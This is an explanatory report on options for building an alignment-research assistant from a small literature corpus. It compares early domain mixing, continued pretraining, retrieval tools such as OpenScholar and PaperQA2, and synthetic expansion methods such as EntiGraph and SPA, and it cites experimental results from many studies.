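DatologyAI's researchers argue for mixing in domain text from the start of pretraining, which lowered their models' final loss on domain text by 0.8% (chemistry) to 2.0% (music). Early mixing worked mainly by reducing overfitting. When the models trained only on domain text, they began to overfit after about five passes. A model that had already seen the music corpus 33 times during pretraining overfit less in fine-tuning than one seeing it for the first time. The small changes in loss came with larger changes in test scores, of up to 6 percentage points on a multiple-choice version of the MATH benchmark and up to 4 on questions about music theory.

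The gain was smallest for chemistry, which the researchers attributed to its similarity to ordinary web text. Music written in letters and symbols looks very different from a web page. Alignment writing is closer to web text than either, since much of it is blog posts in ordinary English, so the group should expect a gain of 0.8% or less from early mixing. A 0.8% gain on a loss of 2.0 would be 0.016, which would lower perplexity by about 1.6%.

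Still, a model is likely to find mainly the prose style of an alignment post familiar. The particular results and arguments may be almost as rare on the web as folk tunes in letter notation. Average loss covers every word in the text, so a model could learn a good deal about the field's findings while that average changes little.

The benefit of early mixing also depends on the size of the corpus. The researchers cut the music corpus to 30 million and 3 million tokens and repeated the experiment. In short pretraining runs of 40 billion tokens, early mixing helped with all three sizes. By 120 billion tokens, it helped less with the two smaller corpora and sometimes did harm.

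For the 30-million-token music corpus, pretraining on general text for 180 billion tokens and then mixing in music at 1% for the last 20 billion worked better than mixing it in at 0.1% throughout the run. Both schedules made about seven passes over the corpus, so the later timing itself seems to have helped. With only 3 million tokens of music, the later schedule made 67 passes, and the model still overfit badly.

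At 90 million tokens, the alignment corpus falls between the size that did better when mixed in late in training and the size that did better when mixed in early. The group has little choice about timing, because it can't afford to pretrain a competitive model. DatologyAI argues that early mixing saves money because a small specialised model costs less to run than a larger general one, and puts the break-even point at about one trillion tokens of use. That is 4,000 times the middle estimate of the alignment literature's size. A company with millions of customers might reach that much use, but an assistant for one small research field probably won't.

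### How quickly the gains fade

Ponnock took two pretrained Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and trained them further on reports that American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Each model was trained on 400 million tokens in a single pass, with no general text mixed in. Most of the drop in loss on held-out filings came in the first 200 million tokens, and the curves began to flatten at around 250 million.

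The low and middle estimates for alignment, 70 and 250 million tokens, both fall on the steeper part of that curve, so by this measure more alignment text would still help. But company filings follow standard formats and reuse the same terms every year, so a model can learn their language quickly. Alignment writing varies more, so its curve might flatten later. Ponnock also used one low, fixed learning rate (which sets the size of each training adjustment), and this may explain some of the flattening.

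He projects that models with 32 or 70 billion parameters would need several billion tokens of filings to improve by a comparable amount. The projection deserves little weight because it extends a trend from only two model sizes. If it did hold, alignment research would have far too little text for a large model.

### Choosing the text and the mixture

A group with too little text can widen its definition of the field. Sedova and colleagues tested this with web pages that a classifier had ranked by quality. The top 1% contained 26 million tokens, and looser cut-offs gave corpora of up to 982 million. In long runs, the larger corpora gave much lower loss, despite their slightly lower quality. After 30 billion training tokens, training on pages from the 90th to the 99th percentile gave a loss of 2.33, versus 2.80 for the top 1%.

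The quality of the pages mattered. With every corpus cut to the same size, the strictest selection always did best. With ten times as much text at every level, a fairly strict selection (the 95th to 99th percentile) stayed ahead throughout. A broader selection helps when the alternative is to repeat a very small corpus too often.

For alignment, this favours the broader corpus of 250 million tokens (the middle estimate) over the narrow core. With 27 billion training tokens and a 5% share, the model would train on the broader corpus 5.4 times, giving about 1.2 billion effective tokens, compared with 909 million for the narrow core. The broader corpus is therefore better unless its average token is less than about three quarters as useful as a core token, which seems unlikely because it includes most of the core.

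The group can also use the base model to choose documents. In *Perplexity-Aware Data Scaling Law*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured how well general models predicted medical articles before any further training. Text the models predicted very well (low perplexity) tended to be redundant, and text they predicted very poorly (high perplexity) tended to be noisy or incomprehensible to them. Text in between was the most useful. Scoring 90 million tokens this way takes one quick run of the base model. Someone should read a sample of the high-perplexity documents before discarding them, because a garbled PDF and original work on agent foundations could get similar scores.

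Several formulas can help the group choose h. According to Liu and colleagues, the D-CPT law, which Que and colleagues proposed in 2024 for continued pretraining, predicts performance from the composition of the training text. The group would do a few small runs with different mixtures, fit the formula to the results and use it to choose a mixture for the full run. To limit forgetting, the CMR law (for "critical mixture ratio") gives the largest share of domain text that keeps the loss on general text within a chosen limit.

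Short pilot runs can overstate the best share for a small corpus. In DatologyAI's experiments, a 10% share of music was best in runs of under 30 billion tokens, because the model hadn't yet seen the corpus often enough to overfit. In longer runs, shares of 2% to 5% did better. A group that tests mixtures on a tenth of its planned training tokens could also use a tenth of its corpus, which keeps r the same. This only partly solves the problem, because the best r changes with the size of the corpus.

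An alignment assistant that has to write and run experiments should probably get some code and mathematics in its general text, not just web pages. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) compared 52 open models whose makers had documented their training data. Code and mathematics were associated with faster improvement on programming tests, while books and encyclopedias were associated with slower improvement. These are mostly correlations among older models, with at most 20 billion parameters.

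### How to tell that training is going wrong

The clearest sign of overfitting is a rising loss on domain text that the model has not trained on. Training loss does not reveal overfitting. In Muennighoff and colleagues' experiments, the models with the fewest unique tokens had the best training loss and the worst test loss. Ponnock held out 4 million tokens of filings to check for overfitting, and the same amount could be held out from a corpus of 90 million.

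For alignment text, the group has to hold out every version of a test document from training. If a post is in the test set and its cross-posted copy is in the training set, a model that memorises the copy will appear to be improving. Holding out everything written after a certain date is safer and closer to how researchers would use the assistant.

The second danger is forgetting. The standard protection is to mix general text into the training (replay), and a little may be enough. Béthune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting During Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* that including 1% pretraining data in the fine-tuning mixture was enough to prevent forgetting. A run with 95% general text should therefore be safe, as long as that text is at least as good as the base model's training data. Even without replay, Ponnock saw almost no change in loss on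 Wikipedia text, perhaps because his learning rate was so low.

Replay helped domain performance less in DatologyAI's experiments. Using 10% general text in later training slowed overfitting, but the model still did worse on music than one trained on music from the start.

Loss on general text may also not reflect the abilities that users notice first. The group should check that its model still follows instructions, writes working code and admits when it doesn't know something. It should repeat these checks after fine-tuning, because that is when AstroLLaMA 70B got worse at answering questions.

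The hardest failure to notice is a model learning the field's style without learning its content. Ponnock thinks the additional filings mainly refined his models' use of terminology and phrasing. An alignment model could similarly learn to write about "deceptive alignment" or "scalable oversight" in the tone of a forum post, and sound more expert without being more accurate.

The group can detect this by asking the closed-book questions before and after training. It can also build a small version of BrainBench from held-out alignment abstracts. If training lowers the loss on the real and altered versions of these abstracts by the same amount, the model has probably learned how they sound but little about which results are true.

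Even real gains in knowledge can be modest. Sedova and colleagues gave their 539-million-parameter model 20 times as much unique German text, which raised its average score on German tests from 38.8% to 42.6%. Its English average fell from 51.3% to 48.6%, because the best mixture for the larger German corpus had less English in it. Ponnock did not test his models on any financial task, so his curve doesn't show whether the extra filings would make the model more useful to an analyst. None of these studies measured help with research. To measure it, the group would have to give alignment researchers unlabelled answers from the trained model and its base model, and ask which they would rather work with.

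## Retrieval instead of training, and keeping up with new work

Training a model on 90 million tokens of alignment text takes little computing, but the gains are uncertain and the trained model starts to go out of date immediately. For questions about the literature, the main alternative is retrieval, which leaves the model unchanged and searches the field's documents for each question.

### How a literature assistant answers a question

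Suppose a researcher asks whether anyone has managed to train a hidden bad behaviour out of a model. A typical assistant works in six steps, and the group carries out the first two in advance:

1. Splitting. A program cuts every document into passages of a few hundred words, because a whole paper covers too many subjects to match one question well. Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, use blocks of 250 words and attach the paper's title to each, so that a passage from the middle of an appendix still shows where it came from.
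2. Indexing. An embedding model, usually a small language model, turns each passage into a list of several hundred numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. Searching. The same model turns the question into numbers, and the program ranks the passages by how closely their numbers match. This can find a passage about "backdoors that persist through safety training", which shares few words with the question. Many systems also run a keyword search, which is better at finding exact names.
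4. Reranking. A slower model reads the question together with each of the top hundred or so passages and scores how relevant each one is.
5. Reading. The program puts the best passages into the main model's input, along with the question.
6. Citing. The model writes an answer and links each claim to the passage that supports it, so that the researcher can check.

Many assistants now work as agents and repeat some of these steps. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* describes an early example, PaperQA, which has separate tools for searching, gathering evidence and answering, and can search again if it has too little evidence to answer. In the example above, the first search might find a paper that calls the hidden behaviour a "backdoor", and the agent could then search for that word.

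A mistake in an early step is hard to fix later. *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that splitting documents into passages breaks up evidence and that the top results may leave out something important. These weaknesses are real, although stressing them helps the paper's case for a rival to retrieval. An alignment post may state its assumptions at the start and its conclusion three thousand words later, so no single passage will contain both. The simplest remedy is to use the passages only to find the right documents, then give the model those documents in full.

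### Why a small corpus is easier to search

At 500 tokens per passage, 90 million tokens make 180,000 passages. If the embedding model produces 768 numbers per passage and each number takes four bytes, the index takes about 550 megabytes. That fits in a laptop's memory, and a program can compare a question with every passage in well under a second.

Larger libraries need much more engineering. For *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) built CompactDS, a general library of 1.9 billion passages, about 10,000 times as many as in the alignment group's library. The uncompressed index would have taken 5.4 terabytes, so they compressed it to fit into 456 gigabytes of memory. The system searches the compressed index for a few hundred candidates, then ranks them again using more precise numbers stored on disk. The alignment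 group can skip this work and spend its time cleaning its documents by hand, which would be impossible with the 639 million documents in CompactDS.

The alignment corpus is still about 90 times too big for a one-million-token input window. Reading it in 90 batches would cost about $300 per question at the price that de Haan and colleagues' estimates imply for Gemini 3.0 Flash, while reading ten retrieved passages would cost less than two cents. The window can also hold about 65 papers of average length, so once a search has narrowed the field, the model can read every promising paper in full.

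At the middle estimate of 250 million tokens, the index would have half a million passages and take up 1.5 gigabytes, so the group does not need to leave out forum comments to save space.

### Retrieval compared with training on the same text

Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, compared letting a model search a set of documents with continuing its training on the same documents. The documents were Wikipedia articles about American events from August to November 2023, after the models' training data ended. GPT-4 wrote 910 multiple-choice questions from the articles.

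Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) did something similar with events from 2024 in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, using more than 10,000 questions that require the model to combine several facts. Both teams tested Mistral 7B, and guessing would score 25% on either test.

| Mistral 7B | Ovadia and colleagues, 2023 events | Yang and colleagues, 2024 events |
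|---|---|---|
| On its own | 48.1% | 27.6% |
| With retrieval | 87.5% | 65.4% |
| After training on the articles | 50.4% | 32.0% |
| After training on the articles and ten paraphrases of each passage | 58.8% | Not tested |
| After training on the articles, with retrieval | 81.0% | Not tested |
| After training on questions about the same events | Not tested | 81.3% |

Retrieval raised the scores by 38 to 39 points, while training on the plain articles raised them by only 2 to 4. But Llama 2 7B fell from 35.3% to 21.9% after training on the 2023 articles. Combining the methods did not help on new events, where the trained Mistral did worse with retrieval than the original did. The differences were smaller on subjects that were probably in the models' pretraining data. In astronomy, for example, Mistral scored 62.5% on its own, 65.1% after training, 67.8% with retrieval and 69.7% with both.

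These comparisons favour retrieval. The questions came from the same articles that the search covered, so there was almost always a passage with the answer. The training was also fairly light. Ovadia and colleagues made at most five passes over the text, while Yang and colleagues made 20 but trained only a small set of added parameters. Ovadia and colleagues also tried giving the model different numbers of passages, and their main results mostly use the number that scored best. In one anatomy test, Mistral scored 61.5% with one passage, 68.1% with two and 62.2% with five. Choosing the best number afterwards makes retrieval look a little better than it would be in use. But these effects are too small to explain a gap of more than 30 points.

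The 81.3% in the last row needs more caution. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training questions and GPT-4 wrote the test questions, but both worked from the same short passages, so many of the training questions probably covered the tested facts. Unlike the other versions, the model also learned to pick from a list of options. Still, the result suggests that a model learns more from questions about a text than from the text alone, as AstroSage's makers also seem to have found. Training on many machine-written texts about a small corpus, as in the EntiGraph method, can also narrow retrieval's lead.

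### Whether a bigger library helps

Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, built MassiveDS, a searchable library of 1.4 trillion tokens from the web, books, scientific papers, code and other sources. They tested models with random samples of the library in a range of sizes. Scores on factual questions kept rising as the library grew. Llama 2 7B with fewer than 100 billion tokens to search beat Llama 2 13B without retrieval.

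With the whole library, Llama 2 7B improved from 64.1% to 77.0% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but only from 45.8% to 49.3% on MMLU, a broad exam that requires more reasoning. It gained about 3 points on medical exam questions.

Retrieval could still work well for a field with only 90 million tokens. A random sample of the web has to be very large before it contains the answer to a particular question, whereas an alignment library would consist of documents about alignment. Another result from the same study supports this. On Natural Questions, whose answers come from Wikipedia, a library containing only Wikipedia scored 34.6%, the same as all of MassiveDS, even though it had only a few billion tokens, several hundred times fewer. Making a library bigger adds little if it already contains the answers and the search can find them.

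Bigger libraries also do little harm. Shao and colleagues found that the search tended to return documents from the right subject even when most of the library was about something else. The alignment group could therefore add machine-learning papers and textbooks without crowding alignment work out of the search results.

CompactDS raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score on a set of difficult exams from 48.3% to 55.1%, and its score on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 39.8% to 53.1%. When Lyu and colleagues tested each source separately, mathematical web pages raised the average to 51.6% and educational text raised it to 51.3%, but arXiv papers lowered it slightly, to 48.0%. Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek had found much the same when they trained a model on arXiv papers to improve its mathematics. Research papers are useful for looking up results but don't help much with exam problems,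 so an assistant that helps to design experiments might benefit from textbooks, software documentation and worked examples as well as the alignment literature.

The alignment group's base model may already have been trained on much of the library. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models with up to 3 billion parameters from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in each model's training data. For their larger models, searching text from the pretraining data gave 72% to 92% of the improvement that came from searching new text. Improvement was measured by how much more probable the correct answer became under the model. Retrieving a document can evidently still help when it was already in the training data, as one among billions.

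Singh and colleagues also found that a library with one token per model parameter gave a median of 91% of the largest gain. An 8-billion-parameter model would need 8 billion tokens to reach that ratio, about 90 times the alignment corpus. The figure comes from random web text and general questions, so it is not a minimum size for a specialised library. On most of the multiple-choice tests, retrieval improved accuracy more for larger models with more pretraining, which favours giving the library to the strongest general model the group can afford.

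### OpenScholar, PaperQA2 and their successors

OpenScholar, built by researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and elsewhere, searches 45 million open-access papers. It collects passages from its own index, a keyword search of abstracts and a web search. A reranker then chooses the best passages, taking at most three from any one paper and giving some extra weight to highly cited papers.

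The main model writes a draft, then up to three comments on how to improve it. If a comment identifies missing material, such as results from another type of task, the system searches again before revising. Finally, the model checks for claims that need a citation but lack one, and adds the missing citations. A source added at this stage may support the sentence, but the model did not base the sentence on it, so the match may be loose.

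Asai and colleagues had 16 scientists compare OpenScholar's answers with 108 answers by doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, who had spent about an hour on each. The scientists preferred OpenScholar 51% of the time when it used a specially trained 8-billion-parameter model, and 70% of the time when it used GPT-4o. They preferred GPT-4o without OpenScholar only about a third of the time. GPT-4o alone invented 78% to 90% of its citations when asked for recent literature.

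Length may partly explain why the scientists preferred OpenScholar's answers. According to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*, the two versions of OpenScholar wrote 1,447 and 706 words on average, compared with 424 for the experts. The scientists liked that the longer answers covered more, but an expert with more time could also have covered more.

PaperQA2, a later version of PaperQA, can follow citations from one paper to another. It also has a language model summarise each passage in relation to the question before the main model reads it. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024) reports that about 85% of the answers PaperQA2 gave to a set of difficult biology questions were correct, compared with about 74% for human experts. PaperQA2 declined to answer more often than the experts did, so both got about the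 same share of all the questions right.

The same team used PaperQA2 to look for claims in biology papers that other papers contradict. It found an average of 2.3 per paper, and experts agreed with 70% of them. The experts were told to judge only whether the statements conflicted, not which was true. Such a tool could be very useful to an alignment group for locating disagreements, but researchers would still have to settle them.

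OpenScholar with its small model beat both GPT-4o alone and PaperQA2 on correctness by 5% to 7%. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) describes how OpenScholar led to the report writer in Asta, Ai2's research assistant, and to DR Tulu, which searches in several steps to write longer reports. General models with web search can now do much of the same work.

*LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test, asking 105 researchers with experience of writing AI papers to compare unlabelled literature reviews on topics they knew well. Human drafts beat the AI systems in 77% of the 904 comparisons that had a clear winner. GPT-5.2 with search was the best AI system. It nearly matched the human drafts on how well citations supported the claims (rated 1,537 to their 1,566), but trailed them most on organising the field (1,322 to 1,503) and suggesting research (1,273 to 1,522).

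Newer models have probably closed some of this gap, but the pattern is still informative. GPT-5.2 could find and cite papers nearly as well as people, but was worse at explaining how they fit together. Searching more did not fix this. Sonar Deep Research used over eight times as many tokens per review as GPT-5.2 and got a lower overall rating.

The study also gives reason for caution about using a language model as the judge. Zhao and colleagues had Qwen3 235B judge the same reviews, and it ranked GPT-5.2 first and the human drafts near the bottom. DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed with Qwen about three quarters of the time, so using two AI judges would not have revealed the problem.

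Searches can also miss many relevant papers without the user noticing. Kudelka (2026), in *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows*, ran four widely available AI tools several times on the same request and compared the results with a set of papers assembled by a librarian. Given ordinary questions, the tools often found too few papers, and their lists overlapped little with the librarian's. Structured keyword queries worked better, but the results still changed from run to run. A group that needs every relevant paper should repeat its searches with different wording and combine the results. Because the field has only about 4,000 papers, the group could even have a cheap model check every abstract.

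### Learning from a book in the input

Retrieval depends on a model being able to use material it has never seen. Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, using Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. They gave models a grammar of the language, a word list and some translated sentences. They scored the models' translations with chrF, which measures how many short strings of letters match a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. The best models scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

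Those models could take in only part of the book at a time. In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the full materials in its input, translated into Kalamang about as well as the person had. The model appeared to have learned the language by reading its grammar book.

Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) then separated the book's explanations from its example sentences, in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* Almost all the improvement in translation came from the examples, which appear next to their English translations. Information about grammar did help on other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence was grammatical.

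The group should therefore give the assistant material that matches the task. For a question about what a paper claims, that is the paper itself. When the assistant is helping to design an experiment, a few complete designs with their results may be more useful than an essay on good experimental practice. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that records of earlier experiments greatly improve predictions about new ones.

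### How quickly a model's knowledge goes out of date

People use a model for months or years after its training data ends, and making the model larger helps very little with events after that date. In a test on 2025 news in *RING* (2026), Qwen3 8B on its own answered 6.75% of the English questions correctly, and the 14-billion-parameter version answered 7.26%.

The loss depends on how fast the field grows. If the alignment literature grows by 20% a year, one sixth of it is less than a year old, and nearly a third is less than two years old. The share is much higher in the fastest-growing part of the field, where more than half of the conference papers that *Whose Safety?* counted from 2020 to 2025 appeared in 2025. A model with a cutoff at the end of 2024 would have missed most of the work from 2025.

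Even papers from just before the training cutoff are likely to be poorly covered, because people have had little time to write the citations, summaries and arguments that help a model learn a paper's results. Researchers are also most likely to ask about the newest work.

The group could retrain its model regularly. Repeating the 3-billion-parameter run from the previous section every month would cost $16,000 to $22,000 a year in computing, and each run on the scale of AstroSage 70B would cost about $420,000. The group would also have to repeat the tests for forgetting on each new version.

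Updating a model takes less computing than training a new one. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) updated a model with 114 successive snapshots of the web from 2013 to 2024, mixing a fixed share of older text into each update. With the right learning-rate schedule, the updated model reached about the same loss as models trained from scratch, using 2.6 times less computing. Replaying old text was essential for general web pages but less helpful in some specialised domains, where it can take training time away from newer text. The study shows that a well-funded developer can keep a general model current at a reasonable cost. For a small group, however, even updating a model means another training run and another round of tests.

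Adding a paper to a library takes seconds. At 20% annual growth, a corpus of 90 million tokens gains about 18 million a year, or roughly 100 passages a day. Shao and colleagues' embedding model has 177 million parameters and processes each passage only once. One graphics processor could run it over the whole alignment corpus in a few minutes, using about 1/40,000 of the computing needed to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 27 billion tokens. The library will also work with a better general model on the day it comes out, without the retraining that a specialised model would need.

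### Chatbots built on the alignment corpus

Alignment researchers and volunteers have already tried this approach. StampyAI's volunteers built a chatbot on the AI Alignment Research Dataset, following an earlier project, AlignmentSearch. The chatbot split the documents into fixed-size passages, searched them by meaning and had a general model write an answer with links to the sources. Users could choose among three levels of difficulty and hover over common terms to see definitions. Each answer ended with links to related questions that people had answered.

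The chatbot helped newcomers quickly explore a scattered literature, and the links let them check what they read. Its developers called it a very early prototype and warned that it could give wrong answers even when it cited sources. They expected it to be useful mainly for finding existing knowledge and thought brainstorming would need different instructions. It ran on GPT-3.5, a weak model by present standards, and searched once per question without following up on what it found.

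In a 2024 online discussion of the chatbot, one person argued that general models were of little use to alignment experts because so little of the models' training data covered the field. Another replied that many safety researchers spend much of their time on ordinary machine learning and mathematics, where general models already helped. Nobody seems to have measured whether the chatbot made any researcher faster or better, so neither view has been properly tested.

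The group could now build a much better version with the same kind of library. A current model would read the passages more carefully, an agent could search repeatedly, and a large input window would let it read whole papers. The group would first need to update StampyAI's public files.

### What search cannot supply

A model has to understand a passage before it can use it. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, retrieval hardly helped Pythia, an older family of models, on MMLU and medical exams, and even the 12-billion-parameter version stayed close to chance. The OLMo models, trained on more and better text, did benefit. A current general model is far stronger than either, but when it reads a post on decision theory, the group may still have to supply the earlier posts that define the terms. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) argues that a model cannot properly combine retrieved facts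 with what it already knows unless training has put those facts into its parameters. But the paper is proposing its own training method, and the results on multi-fact questions in the table above suggest that retrieval can help a good deal with combining facts.

The model also has to search when it needs to, and for the right thing. *From Memorization to Absorption* notes that a model with partial knowledge may be confident enough to answer wrongly without searching. The group can prevent this by having the assistant search before answering every question. A harder problem is that a useful idea may go by another name in another field. For example, economists have studied for decades how to motivate an employee whose work the employer can't observe. A search about supervising AI systems may miss that literature if no author in the library has connected the two.

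A model may not follow the right passage even when it is in the input. *FineTuneBench* (2024) cites earlier work showing that models do not reliably accept retrieved text that conflicts with what they learned in pretraining. In a fast-moving field, such conflicts arise whenever a new result overturns an old one. Putting the date on every passage should help, as should telling the model to point out conflicts instead of silently choosing a side.

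Search ranks passages by relevance, and a refuted argument can be as relevant as its refutation. OpenScholar uses citation counts to favour influential papers, but those counts are little help in judging a forum post or a paper from last month. The AI Search Evidence Wiki, which collects studies of AI research tools, concludes that research has not yet shown that general models can judge the quality of evidence on their own. Keeping each forum post's votes and replies in the library should help the assistant judge it.

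Finally, a library contains only what somebody has written down, which is one reason search helped so little with the Astro2Method predictions. A literature survey is a sensible start to a research project, and Anthropic's automated researchers begin with one, but the later stages depend on trying things and seeing whether they work.

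## Expanding a small corpus with synthetic text

In the earlier comparisons with retrieval, training on new articles worked better when each passage came with paraphrases. Synthetic expansion goes much further, with a model writing hundreds of pages of new text for each original page. The group then trains its assistant on the new text.

### Why a model needs more than one wording

In an earlier part of their series on how models store knowledge, Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models on six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of these people and tested the models on questions about the other half. Models trained on a single biography per person could recite the text but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. Training on five differently worded biographies per person, with the sentences shuffled, raised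 this to more than 96%. With only one biography per person, accuracy stayed low even with larger models and longer training.

The reason seems to be where the models stored the facts. If a biography never changes, the name, birth date and home town always come before the university, so a model can use all three to predict the university. But a question supplies only the name. When the order and wording vary, the name is the most reliable clue, so the model learns to link the university to it. Allen-Zhu and Li examined the models' internal activity and could read a person's facts from the name alone only if the model had been trained on varied text.

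A model trained on paraphrases that all state a fact in the same direction may fail to recall it in the other. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, for example that Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*. They wrote each fact in 30 ways but kept the name and the description in the same order. Given the description, the model supplied the name 96.7% of the time when the description had come first in training, but never when the name had come first. In that case, it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one.

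Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern with facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79% of the celebrities they asked about, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. Models can make this reversal when the statement is in their input, which is another advantage of retrieval.

Adding more ordinary text doesn't solve the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to infer "B is A". Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that the problem persists after trillions of training tokens because so many facts are rare. They propose training on every text both forwards and backwards, with names kept intact. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026), models given standard next-token training still failed at reversals, while models trained to fill in hidden words got some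 right.

Another solution is to write the missing statements. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) had a model read the training facts and write reversals and other inferences, which were then added to the training data. On the celebrity facts, this raised accuracy from near zero to about the level of a model with every fact in its input. The paper also found that ordinary fine-tuning did better than chance on reversals when the facts belonged to a larger, connected body of knowledge. The alignment literature is similarly connected, so fine-tuning on it may fail less completely on reversals.

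The order in which text presents a method and the failure it reduces still matters for a research assistant. Alignment papers usually name the method first, whereas researchers often start from the failure and ask what reduces it. The group should write some test questions that start from the method and some that start from the failure.

### EntiGraph

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, introduced EntiGraph, the best-known method for expanding a small corpus. It has three steps:

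1. Extraction. A language model reads a document and lists its important people, places and concepts, which the researchers call entities.
2. Relation. The model receives the document again, along with two or three of the entities, and writes about how they are related in that document. It repeats this for many different combinations.
3. Training. The researchers continue the pretraining of another model on the new texts, with some replay of general text.

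The second step provides the variety. A document with 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three, so the writing model has thousands of different topics and doesn't have to keep rewording the same page.

Yang and colleagues tested EntiGraph on 265 articles and short books containing 1.3 million tokens in total. They used GPT-4-Turbo to generate 455 million tokens of synthetic text from these, 350 times the original amount, and trained Llama 3 8B on two passes over the new text. They tested the model on 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the articles, without giving it the articles. Its score rose from 39.49% to 56.22%. Random guessing would score 25%.

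Training on the original 1.3 million tokens made the model slightly worse. Plain rephrasing helped a little, but accuracy rose so much more slowly than with EntiGraph that the researchers stopped after 38 million tokens.

The original Llama model scored 60.35% when it could search the articles, a gain of 20.86 points. EntiGraph training gained 16.73 points, which is the basis for the claim that training recovered 80% of the benefit of having the documents at hand. The claim is accurate, but the benefit was measured on a small model. The search found the right article for more than 99% of the questions, so the 8-billion-parameter model's limited ability to use what it read probably lowered its score. GPT-4 scored 86.09% with the right article in its input.

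Combining the two methods gave 62.60%, about 2 points more than retrieval alone. This is encouraging, because the combination did worse than retrieval alone in the earlier tests on new events. But 2 points is a small gain for generating 455 million tokens and training on them.

Llama may have learned from GPT-4's own knowledge and not from the articles. This can't explain the whole gain, because GPT-4 scored only 51.30% without the articles, less than the trained Llama. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) describes a better test, in which Llama 3.1 8B wrote the synthetic text. Accuracy started lower but rose at the same rate as the amount of text increased. EntiGraph also worked on 15 lecture transcripts from technical courses, which are closer to alignment papers than short stories are, and raised the score on exam questions from 48.26% to 53.87%.

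### How accuracy grows with synthetic text

Each doubling of the synthetic text added roughly the same number of points, up to 455 million tokens. Yang, Band and colleagues explain this with a simple mathematical model. If a document links A to B in one sentence and B to C in another, a language model trained on it may learn both links without learning how A relates to C.

In their account, each round of EntiGraph picks two entities at random. If a chain of stated links connects them, the writing model spells out how the first entity relates to everything along the chain. After t rounds, the share of all possible relations that the trained model knows is approximately:

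share known = p + C × (1 − Σ μ(k) × (1 − a_k)^t)

Here p is the share that the source states directly, and C depends on the number of entity pairs connected by at least one chain. The sum runs over groups of pairs. Group k contains a fraction μ(k) of the pairs, and a_k is the chance that one round covers a given pair in that group.

Pairs that lie on many chains come up early, so knowledge at first grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Later rounds mostly cover relations that the model has already learned, and growth slows until each doubling of the number of rounds adds about the same amount. Growth finally stops because synthetic text cannot connect entities that the source leaves unconnected. The formula closely fits the measured accuracy, although the experiments ended before the plateau.

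### Later methods

Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, have the model generate study strategies suited to each document, such as making a timeline for a historical period or an analogy for a difficult concept. The model then applies each strategy separately and trains on the results.

"Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading" tested Llama 3.1 8B on obscure facts from Wikipedia after training it on the relevant articles. The model scored 16% when trained on repeated copies of the articles, 26% with paraphrases, 48% with generated questions and 66% with Active Reading. The last score matched that of the base model with the right article in its input. On questions about company reports, the model scored 10% with repetition and about 26% with Active Reading, while the base model scored 44% with the reports in its input. Questions that needed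 calculation or reasoning accounted for much of the gap between these last two scores.

A simpler method has since done at least as well. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses seven fixed prompts for every document, which ask for key concepts, a mind map, implications, probing questions with answers, case studies, a discussion between two readers, and a teacher's explanation. With the same source articles and number of synthetic tokens as EntiGraph, SPA scored 57.03%, EntiGraph 56.22% and Active Reading 51.75%. The difference between SPA and EntiGraph is too small to mean much on 4,609 questions, but SPA generated its text with a much cheaper model, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b.

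| Method and test | Source text | Synthetic text | Before training | After training | Untrained model with the documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntiGraph, articles and stories | 1.3 million tokens | 455 million tokens | 39.5% | 56.2% | 60.4% |
| SPA, articles and stories | 1.3 million tokens | 455 million tokens | 39.3% | 57.0% | Not reported |
| Active Reading, obscure facts | Wikipedia articles | 4 billion words | 7.4% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
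| Active Reading, company reports | Financial disclosures | 4 billion words | 6.0% | 26.8% | 44.4% |
| SPA, short Wikipedia passages | About 30,000 tokens | 120 million tokens | 31.3% | 91.3% | 91.4% |

Training came closest to matching access to the documents when each question asked for a single fact from the source. On the short Wikipedia passages, even plain rephrasing reached 86.9% with the same 120 million tokens. So rephrasing may have done poorly in the EntiGraph experiment partly because many of the questions required understanding a whole story. Researchers ask an alignment assistant both kinds of question, but they can easily look up the single-fact ones with search.

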